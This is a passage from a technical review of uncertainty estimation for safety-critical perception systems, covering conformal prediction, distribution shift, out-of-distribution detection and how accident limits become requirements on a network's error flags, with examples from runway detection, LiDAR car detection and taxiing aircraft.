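An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25. Vovk measured a milder case with a spam filter whose prediction sets were meant to miss the true label 5% of the time. Over eight runs, they missed it for 5.8% of messages on average, but for 3.6% of ordinary emails and 9.1% of spam.

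Guaranteed coverage for each input would rule this out. But Vovk proved, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, that no useful method can guarantee it for every possible distribution when exact inputs don't recur. In regression, such a method would have to output infinitely long intervals. In classification with 99% coverage, it would have to include each class in the prediction set with probability at least 99%, so with ten classes the set would contain at least 9.9 of them on average.

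No method can guarantee 99% coverage for each camera image with intervals of finite length, because finite data cannot rule out a small group of images with much larger errors. Suppose that one case in a million belongs to a certain group of similar images. The true distances in this group could be close to the predicted ones, or they could be scattered over thousands of kilometres, with everything outside the group unchanged. The chance that any of 999 calibration cases comes from the group is about 0.1%, so the data almost always look the same in both situations, and the method produces the same intervals. To guarantee coverage when the distances are scattered, it must give images in the group intervals thousands of kilometres long in both situations. The scatter could be larger still, so no finite length is enough.

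A method can formally satisfy the requirement by outputting "any distance" in 99% of cases and an empty set in the rest, which tells the user nothing. Lei and Wasserman show that intervals can approach coverage for each input as the amount of data grows, if the distribution of true values changes smoothly with the input. But a finite sample cannot confirm that assumption either, for the same reason. Estimating only the mean or median at each input, instead of a full interval, doesn't help much, since *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for those estimates.

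Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could achieve a weaker guarantee, coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way is to raise overall coverage. If at most 0.5% of all intervals miss, then at most 5% can miss in any group that makes up a tenth of the cases, even if every miss falls in that group. They proved that no method valid for all distributions gives essentially shorter intervals on average than this one. Getting 99% coverage in every group of at least 1% would take 99.99% coverage overall, which again requires 9,999 cases.

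A guarantee on average coverage limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves that if average coverage is 1 − α, then at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With 99% average coverage, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 90% or more, and at least 98% have coverage of 50% or more. The bound still allows coverage to be zero for 1% of inputs.

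Colombo also derives a tighter bound from the variance of coverage between inputs. Engineers would have to estimate this variance. On a set of small photographs with 95% average coverage, the estimate was 0.007. If that estimate were exact, at least 90% of inputs would have coverage of about 70% or more, instead of the 50% or more that the looser bound guarantees. But the coverage for each image was estimated from only about eight neighbouring images. Even if every image had the same coverage, estimates from so few neighbours would have a variance of about 0.006.

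### What guarantees per group still offer

The impossibility results concern single inputs and arbitrary groups. For a short list of groups fixed in advance, engineers can easily obtain the guarantee by computing a separate bound from each group's calibration cases. Day and night frames, for example, would each get 99% coverage. At a 1% miss rate, each group needs at least 99 calibration cases for a finite interval, and Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100.

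When groups overlap, as "night" and "wet" do, Barber and colleagues compute a bound for every sufficiently large group and give each input the widest interval among the groups it belongs to. This works as long as the list of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. They measure the list's complexity by the largest number of inputs that its groups can divide in every possible way. Once that number exceeds about twice the number of cases, their impossibility result applies again.

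Groups can also depend on the true answer, even though the system does not know it in use. The method tests each candidate class against the calibration cases of that class. To decide whether "pedestrian" belongs in the set, it compares the score for "pedestrian" with the scores of known pedestrians. The sets then include "pedestrian" for at least 99% of pedestrians, however rare pedestrians are in the data. In Vovk's spam experiment, this change brought the miss rates to 5.1% for emails and 5.2% for spam. For a vehicle, the guarantee for pedestrians is probably more useful than one over all objects, most of which may be signposts and parked cars.

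### Conformal risk control

Missed coverage treats all misses alike. A system that outlines tumours in an image may need a limit on how much of the tumour it leaves out. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has a maximum *B* and never rises as the output becomes more cautious. Engineers compute the average loss on the *n* calibration cases at each setting of a threshold, then choose the least cautious setting for which

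(*n* × average loss + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new exchangeable case is then at most α. The term *B* is the maximum possible loss, which the procedure assumes for the new case. With 999 calibration cases, *B* = 1 and α = 1%, the average loss on the calibration cases may be at most about 0.9%. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the procedure is the same as split conformal prediction.

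"Conformal Risk Control" tests its method on images of gut polyps, where the loss is the share of a polyp's pixels outside the predicted region. The limit was 10%, and calibration used 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so individual splits often exceeded the limit. The limit also doesn't prevent serious failures, because an average of 10% could mean that the system misses the edge of every polyp or that it misses one polyp in ten completely. If only missing whole polyps is dangerous, the loss should count polyps that the system mostly misses, not pixels.

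Some important error rates do not meet the condition that the loss never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For example, the share of errors among accepted outputs can rise under a stricter threshold if the additional rejected outputs are correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for such losses, the procedure can have an expected loss close to the maximum. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can make the system far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof ultimately depends on stability, which roughly means that adding one calibration case barely affects the resulting loss. Other stable procedures can therefore have a similar guarantee.

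### Learn then Test

Systems that reject uncertain outputs need a limit on errors among the outputs they accept. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists conformal prediction among the methods that discard a landing camera's most uncertain outputs. But 99% coverage over all outputs does not imply 99% coverage over the accepted ones. If the system discards the half with the widest intervals and all the misses are in the other half, the miss rate rises from 1% over all outputs to 2% over the accepted ones.

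*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses hypothesis tests to find thresholds that keep the error rate within a limit at a required confidence. Engineers list candidate thresholds and assume for each that its error rate is above the limit. They then compute a p-value, the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed in the calibration data, or fewer, if the true rate were at the limit. A threshold qualifies if its p-value is small enough. Suppose the limit is 1%, the required confidence is 95%, and a threshold accepts 1,000 calibration outputs. The threshold qualifies with 4 errors (p = 0.029) but not with 5 (p = 0.066).

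Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one qualifies by chance. The simplest correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, it would allow 1 error in the example instead of 4. A less conservative alternative needs no division because it tests the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, usually from most to least cautious, and stops at the first failure. With the stated confidence, all qualifying thresholds satisfy the limit, so engineers may choose the one that retains the most outputs. If none qualifies, the method returns no threshold. Unlike the guarantee from conformal risk control, this one applies to the calibration set at hand, but it requires the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable.

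The method can limit several error rates at once. In one experiment, the system was allowed to reject at most 5% of ordinary images as unfamiliar and to miss the true class in at most 1% of the prediction sets for the rest. Both limits had to hold with 90% confidence, and the method met them with 8,000 calibration images. It also rejected more than 99% of images from a different data set, but that result is not guaranteed, because the calibration data contained no unfamiliar images.

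### A test on runway detection

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) applies split conformal prediction to the first stage of a camera-based landing system, a detector that draws a box around the runway. The system then crops the image to that box, locates the runway's corners and computes the aircraft's position from them. If the box cuts off part of the runway, corners may be missing, and the position becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. If the box is too large, the system locates the corners less precisely.

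The team, which included researchers from Airbus, trained two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images from LARD, a public set of landing images. The 2,315 test images included both synthetic and real ones. The score for each side of the box was how far the true edge lay outside the predicted one, measured either in pixels or relative to the size of the box. The researchers allowed each of the four sides a miss rate of 7.5%, so that the chance of a miss on at least one side would be at most 30%.

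The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, above the target of 70%. This excess is expected, because dividing the miss rate by four is overcautious when one box misses on several sides at once. The sides of the boxes grew by 11% to 16% on average, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels.

The paper also proposes conformal mAP, a variant of mean average precision (mAP). Standard mAP counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, and combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of objects found. Conformal mAP also requires the predicted box to contain the whole runway.

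| Detector | mAP | Conformal mAP |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, original | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv5, enlarged by pixels | 92.7% | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5, enlarged in proportion | 96.2% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, original | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| YOLOv6, enlarged by pixels | 95.1% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, enlarged in proportion | 96.7% | 52.7% |

The original detectors therefore look excellent by the usual measure and nearly useless by the new one. The new measure exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it counts a box that cuts off part of the runway as both a wrong box and a missed runway. The values for the enlarged boxes are close to the square of their coverage (0.77² is 0.59). By the same arithmetic, about a tenth of the original boxes contained the whole runway. That is still far too few, but a tightly fitted box usually cuts off a little on at least one side.

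The study shows that the method works on this task, but not that it works at a useful risk level. The researchers tested only a 30% miss rate, at which about a quarter of the boxes still cut off part of the runway. They note that a lower miss rate would require larger boxes, but they did not measure how much larger. Because the miss rate is divided among the box's four sides, a 1% rate would require at least 399 calibration cases, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would require at least 39,999. The guarantee also covers only runways that the detector finds, because otherwise there is no box to enlarge.

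### Is an average guarantee enough for certification?

Zouzou and colleagues argue that conformal prediction could help to certify machine learning in aviation, because it adds a formal guarantee to an existing network without retraining it. This is a real advantage for assessors, who don't have to understand the network's weights or trust its standard deviations and can concentrate on whether the calibration cases represent actual use. Barber and colleagues argue against relying on such a guarantee, because patients want a prediction that is right for them and aren't reassured if its errors are offset by a more accurate prediction for someone else.

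The objection seems stronger for safety. Dangerous cases are often rare, and a 99% guarantee can hold even if the intervals miss every time in a condition that makes up 1% of use, such as landing into a low sun. The guarantee also doesn't limit how large the error can be when an interval misses. Vovk points out that the guarantee for one calibration set closely resembles that of an ordinary test on held-out data. Conformal prediction is then mainly a good way to choose an interval's width, and its guarantee is about as informative as a successful test of that width. Separate guarantees for the conditions in the operational design domain partly answer the objection, but only for conditions that someone has listed and sampled.

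A 1% miss rate per image doesn't determine how the misses are spread across approaches. Each approach could have one bad image in every hundred, which a filter that combines successive images might tolerate, or every image could be bad on one approach in a hundred. Engineers can get a guarantee for complete approaches by treating each approach as one case and using its worst error as the score. With 99% coverage, at most one approach in a hundred then contains any bad image, although every image on that approach may still be bad. Calibration also takes 999 approaches instead of 999 images.

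## Can an estimate be required to hold in conditions that were not tested?

The guarantees in the previous section assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. In use they often don't, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner or a car first drives in a snowstorm. A difference between the data used for fitting or testing and the data encountered in use is called distribution shift.

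An estimate fitted on one distribution can fail on another because its correction is fitted to the errors seen on the first. In temperature scaling, for example, the temperature that removes overconfidence on clear images may be much too low for foggy ones. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Query2Uncertainty* that standard add-on calibration methods apply the same correction to every input.

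### Three kinds of change

**The mix of known conditions changes.** The detector from the section on statistical measures assigns 99% confidence to every frame and errs on 0.5% of day frames and 5.5% of night frames. If a tenth of the frames are from the night, its overall error rate is 1%, which matches its confidence. If half are, the error rate rises to 3%, three times what the confidence implies, even though the error rates for day and night frames stay the same.

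**The relation between the input and the correct output changes.** Suppose a network estimates the distance to a runway from the runway's apparent width, and all its training runways were 45 metres wide. A 30-metre runway 2 kilometres away looks as wide as a 45-metre one 3 kilometres away. The network will estimate about 3 kilometres, and its standard deviation may be small because the image resembles its training images.

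**Inputs of a new kind appear.** The weather may be unlike any in the data, or an object may belong to a class the network wasn't trained to recognize. If the object's class is new, a classifier without an "unknown" class has to divide its probability among classes that are all wrong.

Real shifts often combine several kinds of change. In the chest X-ray data used in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), moving to another hospital changes the scanners, the patients and the proportion of patients with disease.

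### What experiments have found

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error (ECE) under weak distortions, but the ECE grew considerably with intensity. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In a smaller experiment, networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on images of letters, and most methods classified the letters as digits with high confidence.

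Shift can improve the calibration of some newer networks, which Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident on ordinary photographs. Distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it can bring an underconfident network closer to calibration. When they tested on a newly collected set of images with the same classes, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Correcting the underconfidence on clean images removes this unintended benefit. At the two strongest distortion levels, the ECE of EVA, one of the newer networks, was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without correction.

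Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar trade-off with real shifts, such as new mammography scanners and different stains on tissue samples. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data, were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. Adding a small number of unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the calibration data also improved the calibration of single networks under shift, even in medical tasks. But it often worsened calibration on unshifted images, and in ensembles it often worsened calibration under shift too.

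A network's calibration on clean images is a poor guide to how it will compare with other networks on disturbed ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) compared 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained, on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud and other disturbances. On clean images from two of the data sets, the average ECE was 0.023 for encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images and 0.024 for general-purpose ones. Under fairly heavy cloud, it rose to 0.44 and 0.25. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles prevented the deterioration. The networks in these ensembles shared a frozen encoder, which may explain why ensembles helped less than in the other studies. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the networks remained so confident that a rule for rejecting low-confidence outputs rejected almost none.

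Several recent methods adjust the correction to how unusual an input looks. Beemelmanns and colleagues model the internal features of correctly detected training objects, then adjust a new object's confidence and stated errors according to how typical its features are. On a camera-based and a laser-based detector for driving, this worked better than standard corrections, both with and without shift. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) applies a similar idea to a network that predicts from camera images whether a system will stay safe. Adding a score for how unusual an image is reduced the average ECE under shift from 0.162 to 0.116. Roschewitz and colleagues tested an earlier method of this type and found large gains on one data set, little effect on many and worse calibration in some cases. These methods are worth testing, but none of them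 justifies trusting an estimate in untested conditions.

### What the statistical remedies assume

If only the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting the calibration data restores the conformal guarantee. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, credit this result to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019). Each calibration case with input *x* gets the weight

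*w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

where *p* is the density of inputs in the calibration data and *q* the density in use. Engineers then choose the bound so that scores at or below it carry a share of at least 1 − α of the total weight. They include the new case in the total, with its own weight and an infinite score.

Suppose a calibration set has 900 day frames and 100 night frames, but the car will drive half the time at night. Each day frame gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each night frame a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so that night frames carry half the total weight. The 1,000 weighted frames are then equivalent to only about 360 unweighted ones, according to the usual formula for weighted samples.

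The method assumes that the relation between input and truth is unchanged and that every kind of input encountered in use also occurs in the calibration data. If no calibration images contain snow, weighting cannot make up for their absence. The method also assumes that the density ratio is known. This is plausible if the change can be described by a few proportions, such as the shares of day and night images, but nobody knows the density of camera images in general, and an error in an estimated ratio weakens the guarantee.

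Other methods give a guarantee for any shift up to an assumed size. For example, if no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between calibration and use, a 1% miss rate can rise to at most 6%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares two ways to describe the size of a shift. One limits how far any score can move. If no distance error grows by more than 2 metres, for instance, engineers can preserve coverage by extending every interval by 2 metres at each end. The other also lets a small share of cases change arbitrarily, which engineers can offset by lowering the nominal miss rate by that share.

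In an experiment with 1,000 clean photographs for calibration and distorted ones for testing, ordinary split conformal prediction failed under every shift. The adjusted methods, which assume a size for the shift, had higher coverage, but all methods got worse as the distortions became stronger. That assumption is the weak point for safety because data from tested conditions can't show how large the shift will be in an untested one. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 also leaves almost no room for a change in probabilities.

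If an estimate has a separate guarantee for each condition, there is no need to know how often each condition occurs. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates in the individual conditions, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A detector that errs on at most 1% of day frames and at most 1% of night frames meets a 1% limit however often the car drives at night. This still assumes that driving in each condition resembles the recordings of that condition. A threshold that works in drizzle may fail in a downpour, even if both are labeled "rain".

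### Can a system recognise unfamiliar inputs?

The remaining option is to detect unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection, and reject them. The detector usually has to learn from familiar examples alone, because nobody can collect examples of everything else. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that detection is not learnable in several general settings, meaning that no single algorithm gets close to the lowest achievable error in every situation under consideration, however many familiar examples it has.

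One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike. A speck in the sky could be a bird, which the network was trained on, or a drone, which was absent from the training data. Accepting such images is better if drones are rare, and rejecting them is better if drones are common. The training data can't show how common drones are.

Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because a finite set of training images leaves gaps, and either kind of input could lie in any gap. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that similar limits apply even if the detector only has to rank inputs by familiarity, as measured by AUROC. Detection is possible under some restrictions, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style. The researchers conclude that nobody should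 expect a detector that works universally.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) replied that these results are more pessimistic than experience with real detectors suggests. They proved that detection is learnable if unfamiliar inputs are separated from all familiar ones by a minimum distance, or if the two don't overlap and the density of either changes smoothly. But they strengthened one of the negative results by showing that a lack of overlap alone isn't enough, even if the amount of training data is allowed to depend on the situation.

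This reply explains why detectors can do well on benchmarks, but it gives little support to a general safety requirement. Under the weaker positive results, some amount of data is enough, but nobody can say in advance how much. A fixed amount is enough if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size. A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is harder to justify, because nobody has seen the unfamiliar ones. A slightly iced lens, for example, may produce images very close to familiar ones.

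A detector of unfamiliar inputs also does not show whether the network's output is wrong, which is what matters for safety. A network may handle an unusual image correctly and get an ordinary one wrong. On the 30-metre runway, a detector that examines only the image would find nothing unusual.

### Does epistemic uncertainty reveal the unfamiliar?

Defenders of epistemic uncertainty expect it to rise on inputs that the training data cover poorly, because training leads the networks in an ensemble to similar predictions on familiar inputs but not necessarily elsewhere. Ovadia and colleagues found that their ensembles spread probability widely over the classes when given photographs from a different data set. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for object detectors. When Faster R-CNN was given images of tattoos instead of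 ordinary photographs, its detection score fell by about 76% and the entropy of its outputs, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, rose from 0.796 to 1.569. The entropy of other detectors also rose, but they still seemed overconfident.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that the usual methods miss important parts of what a network hasn't learned. One is bias, a systematic error that all the networks in an ensemble share. Suppose the noise in a runway corner's position has a standard deviation of 1 pixel, but every network places the corner 3 pixels too far left. Each network learns a variance equal to its mean squared error, 1² + 3² = 10, and the ensemble counts all of it as noise in the data. Since the networks agree, the epistemic estimate is close to zero, although better training could remove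 most of the error.

This effect occurs with a simulated curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with almost no noise. The ensemble missed the oscillations and estimated too much aleatoric uncertainty and hardly any epistemic uncertainty there.

Their other objection is that an ensemble's networks all learn from the same data, so their spread doesn't show how much the predictions would change with another training set. To measure this, the researchers drew 20 training sets and trained ten networks on each. The variation among these 200 networks was larger than the epistemic uncertainty estimated from an ordinary ensemble of ten. Resampling the training data for each network, a common remedy, still gave values that were too low.

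They argue that good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs don't show that an estimate will hold in untested conditions, because such tests mix several sources of uncertainty and their results depend on which distribution shift is chosen. They recommend measuring bias separately, combining several methods and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

One reply is that the total can be right even if the split is wrong. In the runway example, the reported variance of 10 matches the actual mean squared error. Klushyn and colleagues don't attempt the split. They note that their estimate is specific to the conditions in the training data, and they correct its scale using separate data that represent the intended use. Their approach avoids the dispute by requiring representative data, so it doesn't help in untested conditions.

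A practical reply is that ensembles were among the best methods under shift in the studies by Ovadia and Roschewitz, whatever the disagreement among their members measures. Other methods rely less on disagreement. Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the distance to the training data captures some of the uncertainty due to shift, and that a separate model trained to predict the network's loss is robust to bias, although someone has to train and maintain that model.

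The objections to epistemic uncertainty therefore seem decisive against treating agreement between networks as evidence that they are right or that the input is familiar, because networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake. Strong disagreement is still a good reason to reject an output, and the objections seem much less decisive against that use.

### A rejection threshold moved to new conditions

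Patel and Jung tested whether a rejection threshold chosen in one condition still works in another. Their detectors looked for cars in data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures its surroundings with laser light. Each detector was an ensemble of four networks trained on KITTI or nuScenes, two public collections of driving data. An object counted as a detection only if at least three of the four networks found it.

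Patel and Jung measured uncertainty in two ways. One score rises when the networks disagree about the position and size of the box around the car. The other rises when their average confidence falls, counting any network that didn't find the object as having zero confidence. The system rejects detections whose score is above a threshold. For each frame, they calculated the share of accepted detections that were wrong, then averaged over all frames. A performance target sets a limit on that average.

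They selected each threshold with Learn then Test, the method from the previous section that limits an error rate with a stated confidence, and then applied that threshold unchanged in another condition. In that condition, they computed a 95% confidence interval for the average share of accepted detections that were wrong. The test has three possible outcomes.

- **Applicable:** the whole interval is at or below the limit, so the data show that the threshold still meets the target.
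- **Not applicable:** the whole interval is above the limit, so the data show that the threshold fails.
- **Not determined:** the interval includes values on both sides of the limit, so the data show neither.

If the data couldn't support any threshold in the original condition, there was nothing to transfer. This happened at every attempt with limits of 0.1% and 0.01%. The researchers report 240 outcomes for limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, covering changes in both directions between near and far objects, clear weather and rain, and the two data sets. Each data set had its own separately trained detector, so switching data sets changed the detector as well as the surroundings.

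Of the 240 outcomes, 168 were decided when counted in frames. At the 10% limit, thresholds usually failed for at least one of the two scores when moved from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain. At the 1% limit, only the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI with the disagreement score failed in all five random divisions of the data.

But frames from one recording aren't independent. In nuScenes, consecutive annotated frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same position. When each recorded sequence is counted as one case, only 5 of the 240 outcomes are decided, all of them "applicable" at the 10% limit. The many decisions in the frame count therefore overstate the evidence, and 150 nuScenes sequences and 45 KITTI drives are too few to show whether the thresholds work.

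Meeting the target could also mean rejecting most correct detections. A frame without accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a threshold that rejects nearly everything meets any limit. The transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit in the frame count accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds selected in the condition itself did little better, with a median of at most 33%. Patel and Jung therefore report retention with every "applicable" outcome and call for a second target on missed cars.

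### Why ranking measures miss the failure

The table shows the main transfers in which thresholds failed when counted in frames. The last column gives the share of wrong detections before any threshold was applied.

| Change | AUROC | Wrong detections |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
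| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

AUROC fell as distance increased, but rain did not lower it. However, with a threshold chosen to meet the 10% limit in clear weather, the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 0.09 to 0.17 in rain.

Part of the explanation is that a larger share of detections were wrong in rain, and AUROC does not depend on that share. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of correct detections and 22% of wrong ones in any weather. In clear weather, 67 of 100 detections are correct and 33 are wrong, so the system accepts about 54 correct and 7 wrong ones, and 12% of the accepted detections are wrong. In rain, 58 are correct and 42 are wrong, so it accepts about 46 correct and 9 wrong ones, and 17% of the accepted detections are wrong. Patel and Jung measured the same percentages when they pooled the accepted detections of all frames.

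The average over frames rose more, from 0.09 to 0.17, because the wrong detections were also spread differently across frames. One wrong detection gives a frame an error rate of 100% if it is the only accepted detection, but 10% if it is one of ten. AUROC ignores which frame a detection is in, so it does not reflect this change either.

The uncertainty scores shifted between the data sets. The median disagreement score of correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI. A threshold from nuScenes was therefore too lenient on KITTI. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections there instead of 8%, although the ranking was much better on KITTI.

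The rain result is uncertain because it comes from only 24 rainy sequences. These also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain itself may not be the cause. However, AUROC can miss such a failure for mathematical reasons that apply to any detector.

### What can be required instead

No test could show that a system meets a requirement for valid estimates in all conditions. A requirement can instead list the conditions in which the estimate must be valid, specify a test for each, and state what the system must do in any others.

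The list has to describe conditions in checkable terms, such as a range of distances or rainfall rates, and each test needs data recorded in the condition it covers. Patel and Jung treat a condition with an undetermined outcome as unverified until there are more data. If a safety argument relies on several outcomes, the permitted error probability must be divided among their tests. For five conditions and a total of 5%, each test may have an error probability of 1%.

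If a threshold fails in a listed condition, engineers can select a separate one for that condition, or the manufacturer can exclude the condition from the operational design domain. A separate threshold requires the system to recognise the condition during operation. For rain, this takes a rain signal, whose errors count towards the risk. A common threshold that passes in every listed condition needs no such signal. For near and far objects, common thresholds never had a "not applicable" outcome, but they accepted fewer correct detections at near distance than a threshold selected for that distance.

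The requirement should include a response to conditions outside those listed. For example, a landing system could be required to stop using the camera and alert the pilot within a stated time. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can trigger this response, and testers can check how often it recognises specified problems, such as an iced lens, and how often it rejects ordinary images. Since it won't recognise every problem, the system also needs triggers that don't depend on the image. For instance, a database of runway widths would show that the runway ahead is 30 metres wide and outside the tested range.

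## How does a limit on accidents become a limit on the estimate?

An uncertainty estimate needs a numerical quality requirement for each condition in which it must hold. Safety engineers derive these numbers by working down from the harm they want to prevent. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of components that monitor neural networks in use, lists this derivation among the key questions for designers of such components.

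### From the hazard to the network

*Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) describes the usual order of work in the car industry. Engineers first list the hazards of the complete vehicle, assess their risks and set safety goals. They then design an architecture that meets these goals and give each component its requirements. The neural network appears only at this last stage, so nobody can judge whether it is safe without knowing the system around it.

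The engineers also have to say which errors are dangerous. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider "false negative" too coarse a category and suggest more specific ones, such as a missed pedestrian, a pedestrian mistaken for a car, or an orientation that is wrong by a stated number of degrees.

The severity of an error depends partly on whether the system reports it. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, rate the failures of a camera system that detects other aircraft. Aviation grades failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and requires more severe failures to be less likely. In the table, a threat is another aircraft on a collision course.

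| Failure | System advises a pilot | System flies the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lost, system reports it | Minor | Minor without a threat, hazardous with one |
| Detection lost without a report, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection lost without a report, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

When an uncertainty estimate correctly flags a failure, that failure moves to the first row. Safety therefore depends on how many dangerous errors the estimate fails to flag.

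An invented case shows how to calculate the limit. Suppose the responsible people tolerate one accident in a million hours (a later section covers who decides this) and divide it equally among ten causes. Errors of the network are one of these causes, so they may lead to 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. The system uses the network's output 10 times an hour, and 1 output in 1,000 contains a dangerous error. A second channel, such as a radar, misses 1 in 100 of these errors. If every error that passes both the estimate and the second channel causes an accident, the accident rate is

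10 × 0.001 × *m* × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ × *m* per hour,

where *m* is the share of dangerous errors that the estimate fails to flag. To stay within 10⁻⁷, the estimate must miss at most 1 dangerous error in 1,000.

Aravantinos and Schlicht propose judging uncertainty estimates by the share of faults they catch, which the automotive standard ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage. Here it would have to be 99.9%. Testers choose an uncertainty threshold and count the flagged and unflagged faults, so they no longer need to ask what an uncertainty of, say, 0.3 means. This simplifies testing if the system only accepts or rejects outputs, but it doesn't help with a Kalman filter, which uses the size of every stated variance.

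### When both channels fail together

The calculation multiplies the two miss rates, so the figure of 1 in 100 must hold for the very errors that the estimate has missed. A test of the second channel on ordinary cases doesn't show this. Fog, for example, can hide a pedestrian from the camera, leave the network confident that the road is clear, and degrade the second sensor as well. If the second channel misses half of the errors that the estimate has missed, the accident rate becomes

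10 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is fifty times the limit. The estimate would then have to miss at most 1 dangerous error in 50,000.

There is some evidence that such dependence is common. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports that neural networks performing the same vision task tend to fail on the same cases. Giving the networks up to five different two-dimensional projections of three-dimensional digits, to imitate different sensors, reduced the correlation between their errors but did not make the errors independent. Traffic scenes are very different from digits, so the size of the effect may differ. Until someone has measured it in traffic, an engineer has no good reason to multiply the miss rates of two channels that look at the same scene.

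### A derivation for a taxiing aircraft

Pai (2025) derives such a limit in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, for a system that warns pilots when their aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign at an airport. A network looks for the sign in camera images. The pilots are also supposed to look for the sign, so a faulty alert counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance tolerates at a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment of the system allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network misses, then halved this because a flight passes two such signs on average. The system may therefore miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

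The network has time to examine 12 images before the aircraft must brake, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. It misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network fails on each image independently with probability *p*, the probability of missing the sign is

P(miss) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

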